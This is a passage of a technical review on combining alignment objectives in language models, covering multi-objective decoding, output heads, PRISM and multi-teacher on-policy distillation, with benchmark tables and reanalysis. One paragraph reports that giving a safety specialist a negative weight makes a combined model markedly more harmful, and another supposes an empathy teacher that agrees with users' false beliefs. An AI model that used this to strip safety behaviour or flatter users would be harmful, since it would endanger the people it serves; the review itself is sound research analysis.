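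Shi and colleagues also show that when the specialists are imperfect, the KL divergence between their product and the joint optimum is at most 2 · exp(C) · L. L is the largest error in any specialist's log-probability for a reply, and C limits how far the specialists and their ideal versions are from the reference model. Shi and colleagues treat C as a small constant, but the bound grows exponentially with it. In the exam example, C is about 2.6, so the bound is about 27 times L. Small errors also add up over a long reply. An error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, makes L equal to 2 after 200 tokens, so the bound guarantees little for long replies. It also applies only to the whole-reply product, not to the token-by-token decoder.

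In the main test with three objectives, they trained Llama-2-7B specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Reward models gave these scores, with equal weights for the two combinations:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
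| Averaged parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The paper's headline improvement of 12.8% is the difference between the last two means, and the percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scales. The humour specialist alone has a higher mean than either combination, so a provider who only wanted the highest mean score would have done better to use it. The specialist's higher mean does not contradict the theory, because the product maximises reward minus a KL penalty, and the specialist may have moved further from the reference model. MOD had the higher weighted score at seven of the ten mixed weightings. Averaged parameters scored higher at the other three, all of which put at least 0.4 on helpfulness and at most 0.2 on humour.

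MOD's results against joint training were also mixed. Its trade-offs were generally better on summaries, but worse when balancing harmlessness and humour, and slightly worse than MODPO's on safety data.

MOD has a clearer advantage over parameter averaging in that it doesn't depend on how a network stores what it has learned. Attention layers multiply a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix, so reversing the sign of both leaves the model's output unchanged. Shi and colleagues reversed both signs in the last two layers of one specialist. Averaging its parameters with another specialist's then worked noticeably worse than MOD, although the two methods had performed similarly before the change. MOD uses only the specialists' outputs, so the reversal doesn't affect it. Specialists that start from the same base model are unlikely to differ this much, but the test shows that averaging depends on how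 well their parameters match.

Decoding can combine models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences and the other on general feedback. The weights below are in that order.

| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxic output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
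| Coding | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Helpful and harmless | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| General feedback | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| MOD, equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| MOD, weights 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.6 |

The combination was worse at coding than any of the three models when they were weighted equally, but better than all of them when the coding model had most of the weight. Because the models do not share a reference model, the product identity gives no guarantee here, and developers have to test the weights they plan to use.

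The weights can also be negative, as long as they add up to one. When Shi and colleagues gave a safety specialist a weight of −4 and a helpfulness specialist a weight of 5, the harmlessness score fell to −14.9, from −8.3 for the helpfulness specialist alone. Anyone who can run a safety specialist alongside another model can therefore use it to make that model more harmful.

### Several output heads on one model

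Running a full model for each attribute takes a lot of compute. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAH-DPO (multi-action-head DPO), which uses one model with several output heads. A head is the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into logits. Training starts with nearly identical copies of the original head, one per attribute. Each head learns from its own preference pairs through a DPO loss, and the losses from all the heads also update the rest of the model, which the heads share. During generation, the method averages the heads' logits using the user's weights.

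Shen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems accurately and explain them engagingly:

| Policy | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.711 | 0.501 |
| MODPO | 0.728 | 0.737 |
| Averaged DPO specialists | 0.726 | 0.735 |
| Accuracy head | 0.735 | 0.867 |
| Engagement head | 0.727 | 0.884 |
| Both heads, equal weights | 0.725 | 0.873 |

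The accuracy head scored almost as high on engagement as the engagement head. It was trained on accuracy pairs, so it probably gained most of its engagement ability through the shared part of the model. That makes MAH-DPO closer to joint training with adjustable output than to a combination of independent specialists.

On helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, combining the heads with equal weights beat each individual head, MODPO and the averaged specialists on all three scores. The advantage over the averaged specialists nearly disappeared on examples where the preferences for helpfulness and honesty disagreed: the combined heads scored 0.612 and 0.353, while the averaged specialists scored 0.607 and 0.350. In tutoring dialogues, the combined heads were more engaging than MODPO (0.451 versus 0.360) but less accurate (0.689 versus 0.705).

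### PRISM: one policy per reward and one for failures

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that adding up rewards forces them to compete within each update, which produces a compromise that is weak on all of them. Their method, PRISM, trains a positive policy for each reward and one negative policy for replies that fail on any reward. It generates from the combination

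π(y | x) ∝ π₁⁺(y | x)^α₁ · … · πₙ⁺(y | x)^αₙ / π⁻(y | x)^γ

where α₁ + … + αₙ − γ = 1. The positive policies are specialists as before. The negative policy is the optimum for a penalty that is high whenever any one of the rewards is low. Dividing by it makes such replies less likely.

The negative policy lets PRISM favour balance within a single reply, which no product of ordinary specialists can do, because the penalty is not a weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose both of the mixed reply's scores are again lowered to 0.45, β stays at 0.1, and the penalty is one minus the lower of the two scores. The penalty is then 0.9 for the comfort and analysis replies and 0.55 for the mixed reply. With γ at 0.5 and each α at 0.75, the whole-reply combination gives the mixed reply a probability of 58%, compared with 23% under the plain product. With this penalty, the mixed reply becomes the most likely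 only when γ is above about 0.17. Liang and colleagues used a γ of only 0.05 in their test of adjustable weights. They also used a smoother penalty, which they calculate from how each reply compares with others in its group.

All the policies in PRISM are the same language model with different prefixes, which are short sequences of trained vectors added to the prompt. Training a positive policy updates both its prefix and the shared model, while training the negative policy updates only its prefix. The policies are therefore only partly separate. Gradients from every reward still update the shared model, where they can conflict, and different teams cannot train the policies independently.

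The derivation also fits the training only loosely. The combination weights used in training affect what each policy learns, because the combined policy generates the training replies and serves as the reference for the next round, although Liang and colleagues note that the formula for each policy does not contain these weights. They also apply the formula to logits at each token and treat the normalising terms as constants, which holds for whole replies but not for single tokens. Training on replies from the combined policy may partly make up for this, since the policies then learn from text that the token-level decoder produces. When each policy generated its own training replies instead, accuracy on a tool-use benchmark fell from 53.5% to 52.5%.

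For science questions, one reward was for correct answers and the other for a required format, with the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked sections. Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO and with GRPO applied to either the sum or the product of the rewards. Their overall score averages the percentages of answers that are in the right format, correct, and both, over two benchmarks, ScienceQA and the harder GPQA. The table also gives plain accuracy, averaged over both benchmarks.

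| Model | Overall, PRISM | Overall, best baseline | Accuracy, PRISM | Accuracy, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 62.7 | 45.0 | 51.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.9 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69.3 | 68.7 | 58.0 | 56.7 |

The paper reports a score of 71.3 for PRISM on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a lead of 8.0 points, but the GPQA average for that model does not match the three percentages it is based on. Recalculating the average lowers PRISM's score to 65.9 and its lead to 2.6 points.

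PRISM's lead in the overall score shrinks from 17.8 points to 2.6 on the other 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.6 on the 3-billion-parameter model. Most of the 17.8-point lead comes from format. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model trained with PRISM used the right format in 81% of answers, compared with at most 28% for the baselines, but its accuracy was only about 2 points higher than the best baseline's. This model never used the format before training. The 3-billion-parameter model already used it in almost half of its answers, and every baseline raised that share to at least 85%, so PRISM had much less left to improve.

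The tool-use results were also close. PRISM scored higher than GDPO on format (95.2% versus 93.8%) and on a lenient measure of accuracy (53.5% versus 52.1%), but slightly lower on a strict one (36.2% versus 36.4%). PRISM's strict accuracy fell to 34.8% without the negative policy and to 34.4% with one shared positive policy, so both the negative policy and the separate positive policies contributed.

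Helpfulness and safety resemble attributes like empathy and rationality more than format does. PRISM scored higher than every baseline on both helpfulness and safety in all three test sets. Its average was 3.41 against 3.26 on one set and 5.61 against 5.57 on another. Reward models produced these scores, so people might not notice the difference.

Changing the weights after training had the intended effect in a test with three rewards, for correctness, format and length. In one example, a user wanted to buy two cinema tickets. The model called the tool for buying tickets when correctness had the most weight, but incorrectly called a tool for looking up showtimes when format or length did.

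### What it costs to run several policies

MOD has to keep every specialist in memory and run all of them for each token. Shi and colleagues suggest reducing memory use by storing the specialists as low-rank adapters on one shared model, but the computation still grows with the number of specialists.

PRISM runs its policies as a batch, so a model with three rewards processes four copies of the text at once. On eight H800 graphics processors, this raised the time per reply from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds. Peak memory stayed at 63.74 gigabytes, probably because the software had reserved a fixed amount in advance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that memory use and computation still grow in proportion to the number of policies. A test of response time would understate the effect on a busy provider, because the extra copies take up capacity that could serve other users.

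MAH-DPO with two heads used 7% more memory than a model with one head and took 13% longer per reply. The number of tokens per second barely changed, so most of the extra time probably came from longer replies. A provider that always uses the same weights can avoid the small overhead of the second head by averaging the heads' parameters once. Each head is a single linear layer, so this gives exactly the same logits as averaging their outputs at every token. MAH-DPO then becomes one ordinary model, whereas MOD and PRISM need all their policies for every reply, even if the weights never change.

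## Distilling several specialists into one model

Distillation takes less compute at inference than multi-objective decoding because it uses the specialists only during training, as teachers for a single student model. Teachers also give more detailed feedback than a reward does, because they give a probability for every token in a reply, while a reward is usually one number for the whole reply.

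### How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from replies that it has written itself:

1. The student samples a reply to a training prompt.
2. The teacher reads the finished reply. At each position, it computes the probability it would have given to the student's token after the same preceding text. It does not write a reply of its own, so this takes a single pass.
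3. The training program calculates an advantage for each token.
4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of the token y_t, which follows the text y_<t, is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's:

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t)

Suppose a rationality specialist is the teacher, and the student model is answering the person who failed an exam. The student has written "It makes sense that you feel" and has only two possible next words, "hurt" and "worthless". "Hurt" validates the feeling, while "worthless" comes close to endorsing the conclusion.

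| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| hurt | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| worthless | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |

If the student samples "worthless", the update makes that word much less likely in this context. GRPO with one reward for the whole reply would instead give every word the same advantage, including the harmless ones at the start.

The advantage, averaged over the student's own choices, is 0.5 × 0.59 − 0.5 × 1.61 = −0.51. This is the negative of the reverse KL, the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, at this position. The updates therefore lower the reverse KL. Each update treats the preceding text as fixed, so a token gets no credit for leading to later text on which the two models agree.

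In the older method, the teacher writes the replies and the student is trained to predict them. This can teach the student replies it would never have found alone, but the student practises only on text the teacher wrote. If the teacher never writes "you feel worthless", the student doesn't learn how to continue from that phrase, although it may still write it when answering a user. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own replies during training. If it writes that phrase, it learns from the teacher's probabilities for the next tokens how to recover, perhaps by adding that feeling worthless doesn't make it true.

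On-policy distillation cannot teach the student about text it never reaches, however. Developers therefore usually train the student on example replies first.

### MOPD: a teacher for each kind of prompt

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). MiMo-V2-Flash is a language model that has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for each token. Xiaomi trained a general model on example replies, then used it as the starting point for both the student model and specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, search and safety. The student answered prompts from every domain, and the specialist for each prompt's domain scored the reply.

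MOPD never has to reconcile conflicting scores because only one specialist scores each reply. This suits a mixture of mathematics and coding prompts, but the reply to the message about the exam needs both empathy and rationality. Researchers have proposed the variants SMOPD and LMOPD for such cases.

Xiaomi also adds a multiple of an ordinary reward-based advantage to A_t, for example from checking whether an answer is correct. This gives the student a way to improve on its teachers, and on some tests it did:

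| Benchmark | Student before MOPD | Best teacher | Student after MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

According to the report's abstract, the student can "perfectly master teacher expertise", but on web search it kept only 32% of the teacher's gain. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before MOPD, so distillation only had to preserve the score, but the score fell by 3.9 points. Creative writing is the test in the table closest to an attribute such as empathy, because it depends on style and has no single correct answer.

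*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same model but includes only teachers trained with reinforcement learning, which leaves out both of these losses. It also reports a controlled comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The table shows the retained gain. Sequential training means reinforcement learning on one domain after another. Task arithmetic adds the specialists' parameter updates to the base model with chosen coefficients that need not sum to one.

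| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Joint training | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Task arithmetic | 72% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Training on teacher-written replies | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Sequential training | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Plain parameter average | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

Training on teacher-written replies worked well for instruction following but kept only 65% of the gain in software engineering. Exposure bias may explain the difference, because a software task can take dozens of steps, and a student that departs from the teacher's behavior early must take many more steps in unfamiliar situations.

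MOPD's lead over joint training is less certain than it looks from the averages. Most of the lead comes from software engineering, where MOPD solved 50.4% of the problems and joint training solved 48.8%. That is a difference of eight problems out of 500, and Ma and colleagues ran each problem only once.

Ma and colleagues also describe MOPD as more sample-efficient than joint training. It came close to the teachers' level after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. These figures exclude training the specialists, which took 150,000 to 175,000 samples each, so MOPD does not reduce the total. But as with parameter averaging, separate teams can work in parallel, and a failed run in one domain does not force the others to start again.

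### Why the teachers should share the student's starting point

A stronger teacher can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics but did not start from the student's checkpoint. Distillation with the original specialist raised the student's score on AIME 2026 from 54.5% to 65.3%, while distillation with the larger model lowered it from 54.5% to 51.6%.

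At the start of training, the average reverse KL per token was about 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the original one. The student kept writing text to which the outside teacher assigned low probability, so most of the feedback penalized what it wrote, and its replies became less varied. Ma and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that compares the student and teacher on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, instead of only on the token the student chose. This worked nearly as well with the original teachers, but with the outside teacher, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the student solved less than 1% of the problems.

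*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible remedy, Δ-MOPD. It takes each teacher's logits, subtracts the logits the teacher had before specialising, and adds the difference to the student's original logits to form the student's target. The student can then learn what specialisation changed without also learning other differences between the models. If a teacher shares the student's starting point, the target is that teacher's policy, as in ordinary MOPD.

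Developers can also repeat the process when the specialists share a starting point. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the distilled student and then distilled those. The mean retained gain, measured against the first set of specialists, rose from 94% to 99%. Other developers have adopted the method for large models, including GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, according to *MOPD-Router* (2026).

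### Beam: merging an agentic expert with an alignment expert

Most of these teachers specialise in domains that users tend to ask about one at a time. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a case closer to combining attributes. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained two experts from the same checkpoint. The first was an agentic expert for coding, mathematics, science and tool use, and the second was an alignment expert for safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness.

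Reflection acknowledges that the alignment expert's goals often conflict. Safety can require the model to ignore an instruction, and a more helpful answer may be less accurate. Reflection trained one policy on all of these goals instead of a specialist for each. It ranked safety first, then accuracy and instruction following, then helpfulness, and trained in short runs with regular checks by people. Beam therefore uses joint training for attributes that conflict within a reply, and distillation to combine two broad sets of skills.

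The student first learned from both experts' training examples and from replies the experts had written. It still performed worse than the experts, so Reflection continued training it with MOPD, using the experts' probabilities as the only reward. The agentic expert scored all replies to coding, science and search prompts, and the alignment expert scored all those to conversational and safety prompts. For instruction following and long documents, each reply was equally likely to go to either expert. A dash in the table marks a score that Reflection does not report.

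| Benchmark | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| τ³ Banking (tool use) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
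| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy and abstention) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The merged model beat every listed expert on 11 of the 15 benchmarks compared, but missing expert scores make some of these wins hard to interpret. For example, the agentic expert scored half of the replies in instruction-following training, but its IFBench result is missing, so the merged model may not have beaten both of its teachers on that benchmark. The comparison also omits the student's scores before MOPD, so the retained gain is unknown.

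Safety transferred less completely. Reinforcement learning had made the alignment expert 8.3% more likely to refuse harmful requests and 10.5% less likely to comply with harmless ones. During MOPD, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%. If these are successive relative changes, the merged model refused harmful requests only about 3.5% more often than the expert had before reinforcement learning. That is less than half of the expert's gain, even though the expert had scored every safety prompt. The merged model also lost nearly all of the expert's excessive caution, so a provider might still prefer its balance. In the final evaluation, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

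A student that always learns coding from one teacher and conversation from another might learn to switch between their behaviours depending on the type of prompt. Reflection calls this "split-braining" and tested for it by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The merged model reasoned about as well as before, but models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format. They needed stronger conversational cues to show the alignment expert's behaviour. A counselling model with this problem might reason correctly about a distressed person's belief but miss signs that the person needed comfort first.

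### Short replies get too little training

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) built a small public version of MOPD to find out why a student falls short of its teachers. They used SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and three specialists. The first three columns of results are benchmark scores.

| Policy | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
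| Before specialisation | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 0% |
| Each specialist in its own domain | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 100% |
| Plain parameter average | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 33% |
| Plain MOPD | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 36% |
| Joint training | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 49% |
| Task arithmetic | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 72% |
| Open-MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 83% |

Plain MOPD did worse than joint training here, and much worse than it did in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. To test whether conflict between the teachers was the cause, Gao and colleagues had all three teachers score the same tokens. The highest of the three probabilities was more than 2.7 times the lowest on only 0.62% of tokens. Leaving out the tokens the teachers disagreed on most during training lowered the student's overall score by 0.5 to 0.75 points, so the disagreements probably contained useful information.

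The main problem was that reply lengths differed between tasks. The loss counted every token equally, and replies to mathematics and code prompts averaged about 10,500 tokens, compared with 409 for instruction following. Instruction following therefore supplied 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens. Attributes could have the same imbalance. If comforting replies averaged 50 tokens and analytical ones 200, an even split of prompts would give the rationality teacher 80% of the training signal.

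This may also explain why the two studies disagree. Ma and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each reply first, so a short reply counts as much as a long one. Reflection averages over all the tokens in a batch, as plain MOPD does in this experiment. Refusals tend to be short, which could be one reason Beam lost some of them during merging.

Gao and colleagues made three changes:

- They multiplied each domain's loss by its target share of tokens divided by its actual share. With a target of one third each, an instruction-following token counted about 48 times as much as a mathematics token.
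- They then shifted weight towards the domains in which the student was still furthest from its teacher, as measured by the average size of the token-level reward.
- They recalculated the student's probabilities before every update. Developers often save time by using one batch of replies for several updates, but the student changes after the first, so its stored probabilities become out of date.

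The second change works only in this direction. Advantages shrink as the student approaches its teacher. A rule that gives more weight to domains with small advantages, so that every domain contributes equally, therefore puts more and more weight on what the student has already learned. When Gao and colleagues tried this rule, the weight on instruction following more than tripled and training collapsed at step 74.

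The three changes together reportedly raised the retained gain from 36% to 83%. Part of that increase came from different training settings, because the final version also used batches four times as large, with four updates per batch. Plain MOPD retained 54% with the same settings, so the like-for-like improvement is from 54% to 83%. Task arithmetic reached 72% without any distillation and was better than Open-MOPD on code, so the advantage of the more compute-intensive Open-MOPD came almost entirely from instruction following. The Open-MOPD result comes from a single trained student.

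### Choosing teachers token by token

MOPD needs a label for each prompt and uses one teacher for the whole reply. But a single prompt may ask for a derivation, a program to check it and an answer in a fixed format, and each part would need a different specialist. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes TrustMOPD, in which every teacher scores every token and each teacher's weight changes over the course of the reply.

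The weights depend on how far each specialist has moved from the reference model that all of them started from. At each position, and for each teacher k, TrustMOPD does the following:

1. For every token v in the vocabulary, it computes log(π_k(v)/π_ref(v)) and subtracts the average of these values over the vocabulary. The size of the resulting list of numbers, its Euclidean length, is the displacement ρ_k.
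2. It divides ρ_k by μ_k, the teacher's average displacement on a sample of unlabelled prompts, to get a score r_k.
3. It sets the teacher's weight to w_k = r_k^γ / (r_1^γ + … + r_n^γ). Sun and colleagues use γ = 7.

With scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the three weights are about 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04. Dividing by μ_k is necessary because some training runs change a model more than others. On mathematics prompts, the code specialist had an average displacement of 6.33 and the mathematics specialist 4.08, so without this step the code specialist would have received the larger weight.

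The student then minimises the weighted sum of its reverse KL divergences from the teachers. For a fixed context, this sum can be rewritten as

w_1 KL(π ‖ π_1) + … + w_n KL(π ‖ π_n) = KL(π ‖ π*) + constant

where π* is proportional to π_1^w_1 · … · π_n^w_n. The best student therefore has the same next-token probabilities as multi-objective decoding would produce with those weights. Beam's random routing has the same optimum with weights of 0.5, since each context contributes half of each expert's loss on average.

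Sun and colleagues tested TrustMOPD on the public SmolLM3 specialists from Open-MOPD and repeated each training run with five random seeds. They used two training sets, one with single-domain prompts and one in which most prompts combined two domains.

| Method | Retained gain, single-domain prompts | Retained gain, mostly combined prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MOPD with domain labels | 94% | – |
| TrustMOPD | 92% | 98% |
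| Equal weights | 54% | 49% |
| Random weights | 50% | 55% |

On single-domain prompts, TrustMOPD almost matched the version with labels. It largely identified the domains without them, giving the matching teacher an average weight of 0.69 for mathematics, 0.65 for code and 0.99 for instruction following. Varying the weights within a reply made little difference on these prompts. On the set of mostly combined prompts, using each teacher's average weight throughout the reply reduced the total gain of 5.5 points by 0.9.

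Sun and colleagues trained the student on combined prompts but evaluated it on the usual separate tests of mathematics, code and instruction following, so the 98% does not measure whether one reply met two demands. Their specialists also conflicted very little. None scored more than 1.3 points below the starting model in a domain outside its own, whereas warmth training in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues clearly reduced accuracy.

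Displacement is also a doubtful measure of reliability for attributes like these, because it shows how much training changed a teacher's preferences, not whether it improved them. An empathy specialist that has learned to agree with false beliefs may differ most from the reference model when a user states one. TrustMOPD would then give that specialist more weight in the cases where the rationality teacher's guidance is most important.

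## Distillation when every attribute applies to the same answer

Choosing a teacher by task type, as Reflection does for Beam, would send every counselling prompt to the same teacher. TrustMOPD (Sun et al.) can shift weight between teachers within a reply, but a reply to someone who failed an exam needs to be both empathetic and rational in the same few sentences.

Attribute specialists can also conflict more than domain specialists. The mathematics, code and instruction-following teachers in the study by Gao and colleagues differed so little that a probability ratio of 1.25 was enough to put a token among the 20% they disagreed on most. By contrast, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026), training a specialist to reason efficiently lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics from 71.1% to 62.9%.

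### SMOPD: averaging the teachers at every token

In *SMOPD*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) have every teacher score every token. They train each teacher with GDPO, which normalises the rewards separately before adding them, and put most of the weight on one reward, for example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

The uneven weights help with rewards that a policy rarely earns. A yes-or-no reward teaches nothing when all the replies in a group get the same score. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of G replies contains both successes and failures with probability

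1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight replies, this is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 8% when p is 0.01. A high weight makes the few informative groups count for more.

The student then learns from the average of the teachers' next-token probabilities, and from the rewards themselves:

p_mix(v) = α₁π₁(v) + … + αₙπₙ(v)

loss = L_GDPO + λ · (sum over tokens of KL(p_mix ‖ π))

Wang and colleagues give the teachers equal weights α and set λ to 1. L_GDPO, which they call the anchor, is the ordinary GDPO loss with equal weights on the rewards. The KL term is a forward KL, whereas MOPD uses a reverse KL. The forward KL heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to any word that the mixture favours.

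Averaging the teachers' probabilities keeps words that only one teacher supports. Suppose the reply to the person who failed the exam so far reads "One failed exam is" and has only three possible next words. "Devastating" leads only to comfort, "weak" begins an argument about weak evidence, and "painful" can lead to both comfort and analysis.

| Distribution | devastating | painful | weak |
|---|---|---|---|
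| Empathy specialist | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Rationality specialist | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.305 | 0.39 | 0.305 |
| Normalised product | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

*AVSD* (2026) compares these two targets in a different setting, where the teachers are copies of one model given different hints about a problem. The average is the best single target under forward KL, and the normalised product is the best under reverse KL. In tests on mathematics and code, both did worse than a compromise that starts from the product and adds back some of the average's extra support, mainly where the teachers agree on whether to raise or lower a word's probability.

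In the earlier two-token version of the exam example, a student that matched the specialists' average would write the mixed reply only 5% of the time. The anchor can correct this because it scores whole replies on both rewards, and the mixed reply has the highest total.

### How much SMOPD gains

Wang and colleagues tested SMOPD on helpfulness and harmlessness, using teachers with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each score below is the average of both rewards over three sets of prompts. GD²PO is a variant of GDPO that discards replies on which the rewards conflict.

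| Model | GDPO | GD²PO | Better teacher | SMOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.598 | 5.650 | 5.620 | 5.669 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.498 | 5.571 | 5.522 | 5.646 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.583 | 5.605 | 5.308 | 5.590 |

The 7-billion-parameter student came close to each teacher on that teacher's main attribute. It scored 5.12 on helpfulness, against 5.15 for the helpful teacher, and 6.18 on harmlessness, the same as the harmless teacher. The gains over GD²PO were small on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and negative on Llama. These scores come from the same reward models used to train the policies.

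Both parts of the loss contributed. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the anchor alone scored 5.498, distillation alone 5.544, and the two together 5.639. Wang and colleagues explain that the distillation gradient disappears once the student matches the mixture, while the anchor can still raise the rewards. When a reward is rare, the anchor depends on distillation, because the student must sometimes succeed before its groups contain differences in reward to learn from.

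Replacing forward KL with reverse KL lowered the score from 5.646 to 5.563. Both versions had the average as their target, so this comparison does not test averaging against multiplying. They also differed in the amount of feedback as well as the KL direction, because the reverse version used only the token the student had sampled, while the forward version used up to 16 likely tokens at each position. Increasing that limit to 32 or 64 made almost no difference, since the top 16 tokens already held 99.4% of the teachers' probability.

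They also tried giving more weight to teachers that were confident and whose reward the student was failing to earn. On the 7-billion-parameter model, setting these weights per token scored 5.651 and setting them per reply scored 5.635, both close to the score with equal weights. This result fits the exam example, where both specialists are confident, so confidence is no reason to prefer either.

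The largest reported improvement came from tool use, where one reward was for calling the right function and the other for using the right format. Qwen2.5-1.5B used the right format in 8.8% of 80 test prompts after GDPO and in 97.5% after SMOPD, which raised the combined score by 48%, from 1.849 to 2.740. But the format teacher alone scored 2.746, so merging did not improve the score beyond that teacher's on this test. The SMOPD student scored highest on API-Bank, a separate tool-use test, with 87.1% against 83.6% for GDPO and 80.2% for the format teacher. On BFCL, another tool-use test, the student scored 70.7%, below GDPO's 72.6%.

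The GDPO baseline was also unusually weak. Liu and colleagues' own tool-use tests of GDPO produced the right format in 80.7% of cases with a Qwen model of the same size. On the 3-billion-parameter model, every method learned the format, and plain GRPO had the highest combined score, at 2.758 against 2.738 for SMOPD. Using teachers with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 raised the student's score to 2.757.

### Ranking attributes instead of weighing them

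SMOPD's anchor still lets a gain on one reward make up for a loss on another. Jang and colleagues object that in mathematics, brevity cannot make up for a wrong answer. They therefore rank the objectives lexicographically, so that a lower-ranked objective serves only to break ties on the higher-ranked ones.

Exact ties are rare, so a strict ranking would usually ignore everything after the first objective. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a definition that allows some slack. It starts with all policies and, for each objective i in order, keeps only those whose average score on i is within ε_i of the best score among the policies still left.

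In the exam example, suppose a developer ranks empathy first and applies the rule to single replies. With no slack, the comforting reply wins with an empathy score of 0.9. With a slack of 0.3, the mixed reply also qualifies and wins on rationality. A slack of 0.45 selects the mixed reply even when its scores are lowered, which no weighted sum can do. If the rule is applied to averages, as in the definition, a coin toss between comfort and analysis beats the lowered mixed reply at the same slack, because it averages 0.5 on both attributes.

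Choosing the slack is difficult. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller who accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest. They note that, for an earlier algorithm, slacks small enough to guarantee the intended policy are generally too small to express what users want.

### LMOPD: correcting the first failure

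LMOPD, the method of Jang and colleagues, applies a ranking to each reply. For every prompt, the student writes eight replies, and LMOPD checks each one against the objectives in order:

1. On an objective with a known full score, such as a correct answer, a reply fails if it scores below that.
2. On a graded objective, it fails if it scores below the average of the eight.
3. The specialist for the first failed objective becomes the teacher for the whole reply. If the reply passes everything, the student is its own teacher, so distillation leaves the reply as it is.

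The fixed standard for correctness matters on hard problems, where all eight answers can be wrong. In that case none is below average, but all need correcting.

A specialist for conciseness could still push the student away from correct reasoning, so LMOPD also edits the correction. At each position, specialist k's correction is a list with one number for each word v:

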